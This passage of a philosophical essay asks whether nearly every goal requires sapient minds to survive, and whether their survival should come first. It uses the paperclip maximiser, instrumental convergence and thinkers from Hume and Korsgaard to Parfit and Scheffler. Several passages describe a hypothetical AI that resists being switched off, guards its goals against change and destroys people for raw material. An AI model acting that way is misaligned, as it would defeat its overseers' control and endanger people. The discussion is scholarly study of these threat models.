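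These results differ partly because the two models allow agents to care about different things. Gallow lets Sia care about any difference between the consequences of her acts, including whether she is alive at the end. Tarsney's supposition holds only if being destroyed and surviving without doing anything have the same outcome. A paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips, so Tarsney's model suits it better.

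Even so, something can be useful without being worth what an agent must give up for it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* separates the claim that some things would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him in his projects, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take. A paperclip maximiser that survives gives up, among other things, the paperclips it could make from itself.

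### The last guard

Here is an invented example. An agent has turned everything within reach into 10 million paperclips. One thinking machine remains, and its only job is to guard them. An automatic press with no mind could turn this machine into 1,000 more paperclips. Suppose that the only danger is an accident that would destroy the whole hoard, and that scrapping the guard would raise the chance of the accident by *p*. On average, scrapping the guard then costs *p* × 10,000,000 paperclips and gains 1,000. The guard is worth keeping if

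*p* × 10,000,000 > 1,000,

which means that *p* has to be more than 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent. If the guard removes a risk of 0.02 per cent, scrapping it costs 2,000 paperclips on average, so it stays. If the risk is 0.005 per cent, scrapping it costs only 500, and the last mind in the universe is raw material. (The accident could destroy the new paperclips too, which lowers the threshold very slightly.)

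Above the threshold, the agent needs protection for the hoard, but that protection might not have to come from a mind. If a good lock or a sprinkler system would protect it as well, the thinking machine can still be removed. A mind is useful mainly against dangers that nobody foresaw when designing those devices.

The threshold falls as the number of paperclips grows. With 10 billion paperclips it is 0.00001 per cent, so an agent that had filled a galaxy with them might keep a mind to guard against even very unlikely accidents. This gives premise 3 some support on the means reading, but how much depends on exactly what the agent wants.

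An AI might want as many paperclips as possible to exist at one moment, say noon on a certain day. Shortly before noon, there is little time for anything to go wrong, so the AI turns whatever is guarding the paperclips into more paperclips. Nothing that happens after noon can affect whether the goal succeeded, even if all the paperclips melt.

Now suppose the agent wants its paperclips preserved for ever. If scrapping the guard adds a risk of 0.001 per cent a year, the risk in a single year is too small to justify keeping the guard. But the added risk grows to about 0.01 per cent over ten years and about 63 per cent over 100,000 years. An agent with this goal should therefore keep the guard for as long as the danger lasts and the guard can do something about it. The goal's content includes no mind, but the goal seems to require one indefinitely, unless the agent finds a completely safe place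 for its paperclips.

Bostrom's original wording, about *manufacturing* paperclips, gives a different result again. If a paperclip counts as soon as it is made, the agent has no reason to guard it afterwards and needs a maker only until the wire runs out.

A more modest goal could keep a mind in existence for longer. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no better use for its resources, whereas a maximiser always has another use for the machine that does the checking.

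### Whose survival the agent has reason to want

In all these cases, the agent wants a mind to survive because that mind will work for the agent's own goal. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if your top goal is *X*, you won't rationally turn yourself into someone who wants *Y* when doing so would make *X* less likely. But the agent may not need to survive if something else will pursue *X*. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goal may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control.

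In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to keep even its own goal. An agent that gives up a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because the abandoned goal is no longer its own. Keeping a goal could still help the agent achieve it. But if they are right, the reason for self-preservation is weaker than Omohundro and Bostrom thought.

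Either way, this gives the agent no general reason to keep *other* minds alive. A baker can want his own shop to stay open without wanting the same for the other bakeries in town. *Instrumental Convergence*, an explainer on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that a superintelligence would prefer that people didn't build another, since it might have to share the universe's resources or might not survive the competition. Bostrom notes that humans could also threaten such an agent and are certainly made of matter it could use. He allows that the agent could sometimes do best by promoting human welfare, but it would stop cooperating if it came to expect more paperclips from destroying people.

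So premise 3 doesn't follow from the fact that nearly every agent has some reason to preserve itself. Wiley's remark that preserving consciousness enables all other desires and actions seems to depend on this step. Each agent's desires may require that agent, or something with the same goal, without requiring minds in general. A universe could contain one machine and a great many paperclips, and everything the machine needed would be there. (Whether its survival would be worth anything is a separate matter.)

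Human beings are in a different position because they are weak and don't live long. Someone who wants a cathedral finished after her death needs masons, and the masons need farmers. On the means reading, most people therefore have a real reason to want others to survive, at least until the work is done. That reason is weaker for the woman with the oak, since the main danger to her tree over three hundred years is probably that someone will cut it down.

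### Counting goals

Premise 3 is about "nearly every goal", so a single exception can't refute it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, makes the same point about Bostrom's claim on convergent goals, which covers a wide range of final goals but not all of them. A defender of premise 3 can likewise admit that the paperclip maximiser is an exception, but a rare one.

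She has a good case if we look at what people spend their lives on. They bring up children, run for office, learn the cello and look for cures for diseases, and each of these goals is partly about people. Her case is weaker if we consider every arrangement of matter that somebody could describe. An agent might want fourteen pebbles in a row, or fifteen, or a ball of salt the size of the Moon. So few arrangements of atoms are brains that arranging atoms at random would almost never produce one.

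But nobody chooses goals by arranging atoms at random, and listing goals doesn't produce a total, because the lists of goals with and without minds are both infinite. An agent could want exactly *n* pebbles or exactly *n* happy people, for any number *n*. We can also pair the goals, since for any arrangement of mindless things, an agent could want it with nobody there or with somebody there to see it. Counted this way, there are as many goals with minds in them as without.

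Tarsney gives a more careful account of what a randomly generated goal could be. It gives no outcome special treatment in advance, rules out no utility function, and makes it almost certain that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. This is enough for his own question, because his results hold however we specify the rest, but it doesn't settle how common mindless goals are. Suppose the three possible outcomes are that people survive, that only paperclips are left, and that only bare rock is left. A random agent has one chance in three of liking the first best. Now describe the same futures in more detail by dividing the first outcome into 98, according to which of 98 games people enjoy most. The agent now has 98 chances in 100 of liking an outcome with people in it best.

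Gallow draws desires at random, and has asked critics of this method which probability distribution they would use instead. Defenders of premise 3 should answer the same question. They would most naturally count the goals that agents are likely to have, given how evolution, upbringing or training produces them. That is reasonable, but the result then depends on which agents they count. If they count only human beings, the premise may be true as a generalisation about people, but it can't show that having a goal as such commits anyone to the survival of minds.

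### Whether a goal needs a conscious holder

Another reply is that the paperclip maximiser has no goals at all. Gallow notes that we could describe most of the technology that performs tasks for us as having desires only loosely and metaphorically. Bostrom gives the example of someone who says that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about her hot chocolate. If real goals require consciousness, an unconscious machine that fills the universe with paperclips hasn't fulfilled any goal of its own.

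The usual counter-reply is that the paperclip machine's behaviour is still directed at an outcome. It would go round a wall that would stop a rolling stone, or dismantle the wall for iron, and it would open a mine if it ran out of wire. We could predict that it would make more paperclips without knowing how, whereas we can't predict where a stone will end up without knowing how it gets there. The prediction about paperclips would hold even if we didn't call this a goal. Bostrom allows that a highly intelligent system could pursue a given final goal without having anything clearly like human beliefs and desires.

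This shows that the machine would be dangerous, but perhaps not that it is a counterexample to a claim about goals. Someone who thinks only conscious beings can have goals can fairly exclude it, but this helps her very little, because we can suppose that the maximiser is conscious. Bostrom left open whether an artificial intellect would have an inner life, and the example works either way, because a conscious maximiser can still want something that doesn't involve consciousness.

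She could go further and say that any agent really wants a state of itself, such as the pleasure of success or a high number on its paperclip counter. Every goal would then be partly about the agent that has it. But Omohundro expects almost all advanced systems to guard the instruments that measure their success against tampering, and an agent that cared only about a high number would have a reason to tamper with its counter. People also seem to care about more than their own states of mind. If someone offered the woman with the oak a pill that would make her certain the tree was safe, in return for permission to cut it down, she would easily see that the pill wouldn't give her what she wanted, which was for the tree to survive.

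If a real goal requires consciousness, that is also a problem for the four-step argument, which is about sapience. A mouse that wanted to get warm would have a better claim to a real goal than brilliant reasoners who felt nothing.

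## Whether reason requires a mind to value minds

The objection to premise 3 depends on a mind that *rationally* pursues a goal that isn't about minds. A capable, conscious agent that wants only paperclips seems possible, but it might be mistaken in wanting them. If reason required every agent to value minds, a fully rational agent's goals would always be at least partly about minds. The paperclip maximiser would then be making an error, and would not be a counterexample to premise 3, just as a man who adds up a bill wrongly is not a counterexample to arithmetic.

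### Hume on preferring the world's destruction

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume denies that any goal is contrary to reason in itself. He thinks reason has two uses, working out how ideas are related, as in mathematics, and finding out what causes what. Neither moves a person to act unless they already want something. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay the debt, and if he didn't care about paying, the total wouldn't move him to do anything.

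According to Hume, a desire can't be false in the way a belief can, because it doesn't represent the world as being some way. It is like being thirsty or over five feet tall in this respect. People can call a desire unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, or if the person chooses means that won't work. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop longing for it when he learns that it isn't. Apart from such cases, Hume sees nothing contrary to reason in a man who would rather have the whole world destroyed than his finger scratched, or who would choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness.

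By this standard, the paperclip maximiser goes wrong only if it makes a mistake such as using wire too brittle to hold paper together. But Hume also says that reason can neither justify nor condemn a desire that avoids both kinds of mistake, whether it is the maximiser's desire for paperclips or a father's wish for his daughter to be happy. The objection to premise 3 is compatible with this, since it requires only that the maximiser's goal involve no mistake.

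Many readers will still feel that something has gone wrong in a man who would let the world end to save his finger. Hume's explanation is that some desires, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are usually so calm that people mistake them for reason. If he is right, this feeling comes from kindness rather than reason. An opponent could reply that the feeling does come from reason and that Hume has wrongly attributed it to a calm desire.

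### Rationality as coherence

A common modern view is that rationality requires a person's attitudes to fit together. She shouldn't believe contradictory things, or intend two things that she believes she can't both do. If she intends to catch the early train and believes she will miss it unless she sets an alarm, she shouldn't leave the alarm unset. But she can also fix the conflict by giving up the plan to catch it, because coherence rules out combinations of attitudes without requiring her to change any particular one.

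The paperclip maximiser does well on this test, probably better than most people. Because it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, it will never prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. It would be incoherent if it intended to melt down a bridge for wire and then drive its lorries across the same bridge next month. It could fix this by rerouting the lorries, without considering anyone else who used the bridge.

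Sharon Street, an American philosopher, defends a demanding version of this view, on which an agent's reasons depend on what follows from its own values and the facts. One of her examples, taken from Allan Gibbard, is an imaginary Caligula who aims to make others suffer as much as possible and whose aims are perfectly coherent. Street accepts that he has reason to torture people, though the rest of us may have excellent reasons to stop him. On her view, neither Caligula nor the paperclip maximiser is making a mistake.

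Many philosophers take Caligula to show that rationality must involve more than coherence, so they have to say what else it involves. Christine Korsgaard and Alan Gewirth look for the answer in what acting involves, while Derek Parfit and David Pearce look for it in what pain is like.

### Korsgaard's regress

Callicott's distinction between the source of value and its object allows a mind to value a river without valuing minds. Korsgaard, an American philosopher who works in the tradition of Kant, argues that a reflective agent can't stop there and has to value the source as well. She made the case in lectures, available online from The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), that became her book *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). It goes roughly like this:

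1. A human being can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. Once she has asked, she can't act without some answer.
2. Her answer comes from a *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself, such as "mother" or "psychiatrist". A psychiatrist keeps her patients' secrets because that is part of being one.
3. She could have had a different identity, so she can ask why this one should count. Part of the answer is that she needs *some* identity of this kind, because otherwise she would have no reasons and couldn't act.
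4. She has this need because she is human, which here means a reflective animal. If her particular identities give her reasons, being human must matter to her too.
5. So she has to value her own humanity if she is to act at all.

Korsgaard regards this as an elaborate model of a simpler argument in Kant, that people take things to be important because those things are important *to them*, and so must take themselves to be important. Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, quotes another version, in which Korsgaard speaks of "regressing upon the conditions" of anything's goodness until she reaches the power of rational choice. According to Kerstein (2020), in *Korsgaard's Kantian Arguments for the Value of Humanity*, she thinks people who refuse to take themselves to be important face complete practical scepticism, the view that nobody has any reason to do anything.

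A paperclip maximiser can accept part of this argument. It can ask whether to open another iron mine, and answer that doing so will produce more paperclips. Hume thought that reasons always end in something the agent simply wants, and the maximiser's reasons end in paperclips. It needn't think that paperclips matter *because* it wants them, just as a woman deciding whether to become a doctor thinks mostly about patients rather than her own desires. If it never appeals to its own desires, the regress from what it wants to the agent that wants it doesn't start.

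Korsgaard would object that the goodness isn't in the paperclips, so it has to come from somewhere else. The maximiser can agree that its own choices make paperclips worth making, but still deny that whatever gives things value must itself be valuable. A registrar can make two people married without being married herself. Korsgaard's defenders might reply that worth is more like authority, which nobody can pass on without having it. This comparison suits their case better, but the maximiser can say that it never meant to confer authority on paperclips and merely wants a lot of them.

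In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard later restated the point, arguing that when we treat what is good for us as worth pursuing without qualification, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves. This is persuasive about somebody who trains for a career or looks after her health. But paperclips aren't good *for* the maximiser. It would have itself scrapped for 1,000 more of them if the risk to the hoard were low enough, and it is hard to see that as an expression of the value it places on itself.

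### From my agency to everyone's

Even if the regress works, it shows only that an agent has to value its *own* rational nature, as Korsgaard herself says. To be consistent, I may have to admit that your humanity gives you reasons just as mine gives me reasons, but not that yours gives *me* any. For example, two chess players can each agree that the other has good reason to want to win, without having a reason to want that too.

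Gewirth, another American philosopher, tried to close this gap in *Reason and Morality* (1978) by means of rights. His argument takes the point of view of someone who is acting:

1. I act for some purpose that I think worth pursuing.
2. I couldn't act for any purpose without a measure of freedom and well-being. I have to be alive, for instance, and not locked up.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
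4. So I have a right to them, because if I denied this I would be accepting that other people may take them away.
5. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes, and every other agent has the same ground. So I have to grant the right to all of them.

The maximiser might accept the first three lines, since it can't run factories if somebody unplugs it, but it would reject the fourth. Needing something gives it a reason to get it and keep it, which is different from thinking that others do wrong if they take it. A chess player needs her queen, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. Bernard Williams similarly objected that an agent that claims no right isn't *permitting* interference, because it may not be laying down rules for others at all. The maximiser would fight anyone who tried to switch it off, but it wouldn't think they had wronged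 it, and since it claims no right for itself, there is none to extend to anyone else.

Gewirth's argument is more persuasive to people. When people say that they *must* have their freedom, they usually mean that others mustn't take it, and almost everyone whose house is burgled thinks the burglar wronged them. But this only shows what people already demand of each other, and Gewirth wanted a principle that would bind every agent.

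Korsgaard agrees that consistency can't close the gap, but argues that reasons were never private. She relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language that only one person could in principle understand. If a word means whatever makes me feel like saying it, I can never misuse it, and a word that nobody can misuse has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks something similar is true of reasons. In her Tanner lectures she points out how hard it is to hear a familiar language as mere noise, or to walk on when somebody calls your name. If you do walk on, you will probably feel you owe the caller an excuse.

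In Korsgaard's main example, one stranger is tormenting another, and the victim asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. The tormentor realises that he would resent it and think the other person *ought* to stop. He would think so simply because he is a person, and the victim is one too. Korsgaard allows that the argument would fail with someone who couldn't see himself as one person among others, but she doesn't think this ever really happens, because anyone who hears the question as a question has already recognised that someone is asking it.

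Korsgaard's argument requires resentment, the feeling of having been wronged, and nothing about wanting paperclips produces that feeling. A paperclip maximiser would understand if someone asked how much it would mind being treated the same way. It could answer honestly that this depends on how many paperclips would result. It would also learn what the speaker wanted and perhaps what the speaker was likely to do next, which would be useful to it. If a better paperclip-making machine needed its parts, the maximiser would help to dismantle itself.

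She may be right about nearly every human being. Even the egoist she argues against was probably raised by other people and has probably objected to unfair treatment since childhood. But if her argument depends on these traits, it shows only what reason requires of social animals, which don't include the paperclip maximiser.

### Enoch's shmagent

Korsgaard could say that a thing that dismisses all this isn't really *acting*. Her view is a kind of *constitutivism*, which derives the standards of reason from what it takes to be an agent. David Enoch attacks constitutivism in *Agency, shmagency* (2006). He imagines a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks whatever feature the constitutivist says all agents have. If you tell the shmagent that it isn't a real agent, it can ask why it should want to be one. Similarly, someone who keeps moving her rook diagonally isn't playing chess,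 but she might be happy playing "shmess", and the rules of chess don't determine which game she should play.

Constitutivists often reply that asking why one should be an agent is self-defeating, because asking for reasons is something agents do. This seems a good answer to a philosopher who pretends to be a shmagent for the sake of argument, but a weaker one when applied to something that has always been a shmagent and never asks. Another reply is that the standards of agency can bind agents even if there is no reason to be an agent. A player in check has to get out of check, even if taking up chess was a waste of her time. That may well save constitutivism as an account of *our* reasons, but the standards still don't bind shmagents.

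If the paperclip maximiser is a shmagent, a defender of premise 3 can say that it has no goals in the strict sense and so isn't a counterexample. Someone who reserves real goals for conscious beings can give a similar reply. The shmagent version is harder to defend, because the maximiser can be conscious, plan for a billion years and reason without error, and still not count as an agent. Premise 3 would then be true by definition, since anything that didn't value rational nature wouldn't count as an agent.

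### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit, a British philosopher, thought that some aims are irrational because of what they aim at. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for any that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, or that someone else will feel it. His preferences could be coherent, but Parfit thought they were plainly irrational. If he was right, coherence isn't enough to make an aim rational, and the desire for paperclips might be irrational too.

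The view behind the example is that people have a reason to avoid future agony whether or not they now care about it. *Does Anything Matter*, a short article on Parfit's ethics, compares recognising this with seeing that 1 + 1 = 2. It adds that, on Parfit's view, people can also have reasons, though not always conclusive ones, to prevent *other* people's agony. This matters for a maximiser that feels no pain, because it has no agony of its own to avoid.

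Street answers that the man looks obviously irrational only while we imagine him vaguely, an argument Richard Chappell reports and replies to in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She asks what the man is like on the Tuesday itself. If he starts to care at midnight, he is in effect in conflict with himself, because his earlier self has arranged an operation that his Tuesday self will do anything to escape. If he stays indifferent all day, he may be like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't mind it, so choosing it is quite sensible.

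Chappell thinks this second man, whom Street calls Indy, isn't the one Parfit needed. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So he prefers pains that don't make him suffer, and his preference has little to do with Tuesdays. To test whether Indy is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, and has him brainwashed to believe it is Wednesday when the pain comes, so that he suffers fully. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he no longer seems reasonable.

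This shows that Street made the man look sensible partly by removing his suffering. But Chappell acknowledges that his verdict on the man who chooses Tuesday is an intuition, and Street could accept that the man is extremely strange without agreeing that he has made a mistake. She might add that no real creature is like him, so we have no practice judging what is reasonable in such cases.

Suppose the man is still irrational. He cares about agony on six days of the week and can't say what is special about the seventh, so a critic can appeal to a concern he already has. The maximiser has no such concern, so it isn't making an exception. To criticise it, Parfit needs the larger claim that agony gives a reason even to an agent that has never cared about agony on any day, and the maximiser would reject that claim. The comparison with arithmetic doesn't help much, because an agent that got its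 sums wrong would soon run short of wire, whereas ignoring agony wouldn't make any of its predictions wrong. A realist can answer that truths about reasons were never supposed to affect predictions, which seems fair, but then she has nothing to offer the maximiser in support of her claim.

### Pearce on understanding pain

Pearce, a British philosopher best known for proposing to abolish suffering with biotechnology, argues that such an agent would be ignorant. He thinks that nothing matters except through pleasure and pain, and that the badness of agony is part of how it feels. Someone with her hand on a hot stove knows the pain is bad without consulting her values. In his view, other people's pain moves us less than our own because we have only a faint idea of it. A mind that fully understood the world would know every creature's pain as vividly as we know our own, and would want to prevent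 all of it rather than make paperclips.

The first claim is more plausible than many claims about value, but philosophers have still disputed it. Korsgaard considers the idea, inspired by Wittgenstein, that a person who says he is in pain is announcing a very strong impulse to change his condition, rather than describing something that gives him a reason to change it. She adds that this way of putting it has a problem. But if something like it were true, an agent without that impulse wouldn't be missing any fact about what is bad.

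Even if pain really is bad for whoever feels it, the maximiser can refuse to move from "this is terrible for her" to "I have a reason to stop it". It may also lack the kind of understanding Pearce has in mind, because predicting what people in pain will do might not require knowing what pain is like. Pearce can say that it is then missing part of reality, but it could still be far better than any human at getting what it wants.

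If it tried to fill the gap by reproducing somebody's agony in its own mind, it would presumably want that particular agony to stop, and the quickest way would be to end the experiment. If it expected the experience to change its goal permanently, it would have a strong reason not to begin, the same reason Bostrom's agents have for avoiding changes to their goals. Refusing the experience does seem like a failing in someone who claims to be rational, but it isn't incoherent, so Pearce needs a standard other than coherence to say what is wrong with it.

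People who understand pain quite well sometimes inflict it, as skilled torturers seem to do. Pearce can reply that they don't *fully* understand it. But if any agent who remains unmoved counts as not having fully understood, no possible agent could be a counterexample, and the claim starts to look like a definition of full understanding.

### What would follow if one of them worked

Philosophers have argued about these steps for decades, and one of the arguments may be better than it looks. To support premise 3, it would still have to show that sapient minds must *go on existing*, and none of the arguments clearly shows that.

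If Gewirth's conclusion is true, the maximiser mustn't kill or imprison anyone with purposes, but Gewirth derives no right to be born for people who never exist. Korsgaard's conclusion sounds wider because it makes humanity valuable for its own sake. But Kant, whom she follows, says in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* that humanity is an end that people must never act against, not one for them to bring about. Respecting your friends, for example, doesn't require you to make more friends. Korsgaard also holds only that an agent must value its humanity *if it is to act*, so after the last agent dies the requirement applies to nobody. Her argument may not single out sapience either, since she says in *The Sources of Normativity* that a natural extension of it gives the other animals moral standing. Critics of the extension object that a person might value her animal nature only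 as the animal nature of a rational being.

Someone could hold that valuing rational nature means wanting it to exist. Every rational agent's goals would then include the existence of sapient minds, as premise 3 requires. But this is a further claim that the regress doesn't establish. Kant's remark that creation would be in vain without rational beings comes closer, but it is about the purpose of the world, and an agent could agree with it without having to want anything in particular.

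Parfit's claim about agony applies to anything that can suffer, including mice, and a painless extinction would leave no agony for anyone to prevent. He thought there were other reasons too, but the Tuesday example doesn't establish them. Pearce's conclusion depends on whether pleasure counts as well as pain. He gives priority to ending suffering, and an empty universe has none. If pleasure counts equally, a fully informed agent would want feeling to continue for as long as possible, but not necessarily thought. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, points out that an agent devoted only to pleasure would have a use for the atoms in our bodies, just as the paperclip maximiser would. It would turn them into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, so existing people would be no safer and no sapience need survive.

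Carlsmith separates two fears about paperclip maximisers that usually come together: that they will kill everybody, and that a future shaped by their values will be worth almost nothing. He thinks decent people give some weight to the preferences of others for their own sake, even when those preferences are odd, though he doesn't claim that many kinds of agent would come to agree. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their own money on paperclips and keep them in neat stacks in the garden. Nobody has to fear them, and it isn't clear that they are doing anything wrong.

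If Korsgaard or Gewirth were right, a rational paperclip maximiser would have to resemble a member of this sect. It would respect every person it met and make paperclips only from matter that nobody else was using. If people later died out through no fault of its own, it would be free to make paperclips from the remaining matter too.

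## Whether survival should come first

According to premise 4, the survival of sapient minds matters more than other goals or has to come before them. If nearly every goal did require their survival, people would have reason to care about it for the sake of those goals. But a prerequisite gets its value only from what it makes possible.

Survival's borrowed worth can add up across the goals that depend on it. If a ferry is the only way to reach an island, losing it is worse for the islanders than losing any one shop, since every shop depends on it. In the same way, survival could outweigh any single goal, though not all of them together. But survival makes torture and injustice possible as well as friendship and music, so its borrowed worth depends on how the good compares with the bad.

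A goal may have to be met before others without mattering more than they do. The islanders may have to mend the ferry before they can restock the shops, but once it runs reliably, they will probably do better to spend the next pound on something else. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom proposes a rule called maxipok: people who want to do the most good should concentrate on reducing *existential risks*, which threaten the entire future of humanity. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against making this the sole priority, because people can also improve the long-term future in other ways. An exclusive focus would make sense if the likely futures fell into two groups, one far better than the other, with little in between.

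### Scheffler on living without successors

In *The Afterlife*, by which he means other people's lives after our deaths, Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal life span but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects few people to dismiss this on the grounds that they won't be there, which suggests that people care about some things they will never experience. He also doubts that many would decide whether to welcome the asteroid by weighing the joy it would end against the cruelty it would end.

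He thinks people would lose interest in much of what they do now. A cancer researcher would have two reasons to stop, since a cure may be decades away, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only for a short time. Much other science would suffer in the same way, and so would political reform. Fewer people would want children, and writers might wonder who they were writing for.

Some of the horror in the first scenario is about friends and family dying early, so Scheffler adds a second from P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile and the last recorded birth was more than twenty-five years ago. Nobody has to die early, but people sink into apathy anyway, and the government opens pornography shops because people are losing interest even in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details. His *afterlife conjecture* is that people in such a world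 would lose confidence in the value of many activities, stop seeing reasons to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. Yet everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and nobody treats that as a crisis. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the arrival of strangers who don't yet exist matters more to us than our own survival.

Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, accepts the conjecture but not this conclusion. People have always known they will die, and have chosen their projects with that in mind. A fair comparison would be with people who believed they were immortal and then discovered they weren't. Altshuler sees no reason to think their projects would hold up any better. He thinks people care about later generations partly because it gives them a way to survive their own deaths.

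The conjecture is also about *confidence* that others will follow us. If an undetected asteroid is going to hit the Earth next century, the cancer researcher will go on working as happily as before, because her enthusiasm depends on what she believes about the future, whether or not it is true.

Scheffler partly answers this by imagining a mineral whose absence from our diet would make us lose confidence in our pursuits. We would need the mineral, but we wouldn't care about it in its own right, and running out of it wouldn't be a *reason* to think less of our pursuits. Future people are different on both counts. He is surely right that many people want humanity to continue for its own sake, but this makes survival one more final goal, which they still have to weigh against their others.

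Some projects might even gain from the end of humanity. Altshuler's example is protecting the African rhino from humans. This would be pointless if an asteroid were about to kill the rhinos too, but it could become more urgent in the infertile world, because rhinos that survived until the last people died would then be safe from humans.

### What Frankfurt thinks would keep its value

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher who commented on the lectures, thought people would go on valuing whatever they value for its own sake. His examples in *How the Afterlife Matters* (Oxford University Press) are music, friendship and creative activity. A painter could take enormous satisfaction in producing a marvellous picture even if nobody would be around to admire it a month after her death.

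Altshuler replies that someone can think an activity valuable and still see no point in doing more of it. He imagines Frankfurt stranded on an island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will cover the island before anyone finds it. Altshuler suspects that most people in Frankfurt's place wouldn't bother writing a response to Scheffler. He also thinks that an achievement is incomplete without an audience.

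But on the island there are no living readers either, not just no future ones. Altshuler says approval has to last, because otherwise an author can't tell whether her work is good or merely fashionable. That may be true of philosophy, but a cook whose guests loved their dinner doesn't need later generations to praise it.

Scheffler and Frankfurt both predict how people would feel, and each could be right about some people. Neither prediction settles what the activities would be worth. A depressed man may lose interest in his friends, but this doesn't make friendship worthless. Scheffler would say that the last generation, unlike the depressed man, would have a reason for losing interest. That reason is obvious for cancer research but much harder to identify for dinner with friends.

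Frankfurt's view also helps with a worry that Mark Johnston raised when he reviewed the lectures in *Death and the Afterlife* for Boston Review. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Johnston objects that if Scheffler is right, life is a Ponzi scheme, because the present generation can have meaningful lives only if there is an endless stream of new generations. Humanity will end some day, so the scheme would have to collapse.

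Suppose, though, that each generation's activities are worth 1 by themselves, plus half of what the next generation's activities are worth. The last generation gets 1, the one before it gets 1.5, the one before that gets 1.75, and generations far from the end get almost 2. The last people lose a lot, as Scheffler expects, but nobody's life becomes pointless. If the activities were worth 0 by themselves, every generation would get 0, which is what Johnston fears. Frankfurt's examples give us reason to think that the activities are worth more than 0 by themselves.

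### Dying out and having died out

"Extinction" can mean the process of dying out or the state of nobody being left, much as people distinguish dying from being dead. The misery of James's last generation is part of the process. If everyone vanished painlessly and without warning, nobody would have time to lose heart.

Almost everyone agrees that human extinction could be terrible, since the most likely ways for it to happen involve huge numbers of early and painful deaths. Some philosophers think such harms to the people alive at the time are the only thing that would make it bad. Jan Narveson held that there would be nothing bad about people freely choosing not to have children, even if humanity ended as a result. On a view like this, a plague that killed everyone would be the worst possible plague only because no other could kill as many people.

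Others think the absence of people after extinction would be a further loss. Sidgwick wrote that, for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though he saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy. Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also prevent later generations from existing. Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could live in those generations if humanity lasted another ten million years at the same population, with lifespans of about a century.

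Somebody who cares only about the process of dying out has excellent reasons to prevent most extinctions, but no reason to put survival ahead of preventing the same amount of suffering and death from another cause. Premise 4 is therefore true only if being extinct is bad too.

Everyone now alive will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that the key difference if humanity survives is that others will outlive them, and asks why that should matter. One answer is that those others could have good lives. As Knutzen (2023) puts the case in *Unfinished Business*, survival is good as long as conditions allow people to flourish and the ratio of happy to unhappy lives stays favourable. On this view, survival is valuable because of the lives it leads to, and it loses that value if they turn out badly.

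Another answer is that people have begun projects that only later generations can finish, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. This is a reason to keep going until the work is done, and perhaps to choose the next project with some care.

### Whether humanity is worth keeping for its own sake

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people have a duty to ensure that human beings always exist. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that humans are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility for their actions. He called them the "foothold for a moral universe in the physical world" and thought that right and wrong would disappear with them. He therefore told people to make sure the effects of their actions don't destroy the possibility of human life in the future.

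Jonas, like Kant, gives a reason for singling out sapient minds. His is that only they can be responsible for anything, whereas mice, for example, can only feel. It is less clear why a world needs responsible beings. Only firefighters can put out fires, but a town would have no reason to keep them if there were never going to be another fire. Similarly, if responsible beings matter because they look after others, a universe with nobody to look after doesn't need them. Jonas's argument works only if responsibility is worth having for its own sake, and the firefighter example may give little reason to think so to someone who doesn't already.

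Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as natural wonders, great works of art and whole cultures are. The right response to something with final value is to want to sustain it. This reason has a clear advantage over counting happy lives, because a person who loves a language wants it to survive but needn't want as many people as possible to speak it. Scheffler similarly says that valuing something comes close, by definition, to wanting it to last.

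The comparison with art may also be a problem for premise 4. People who care about a cathedral think a city should spend money on its roof, but they don't think the roof should come before everything else the city does. If humanity is worth sustaining in the way a cathedral is, survival is one important aim among several.

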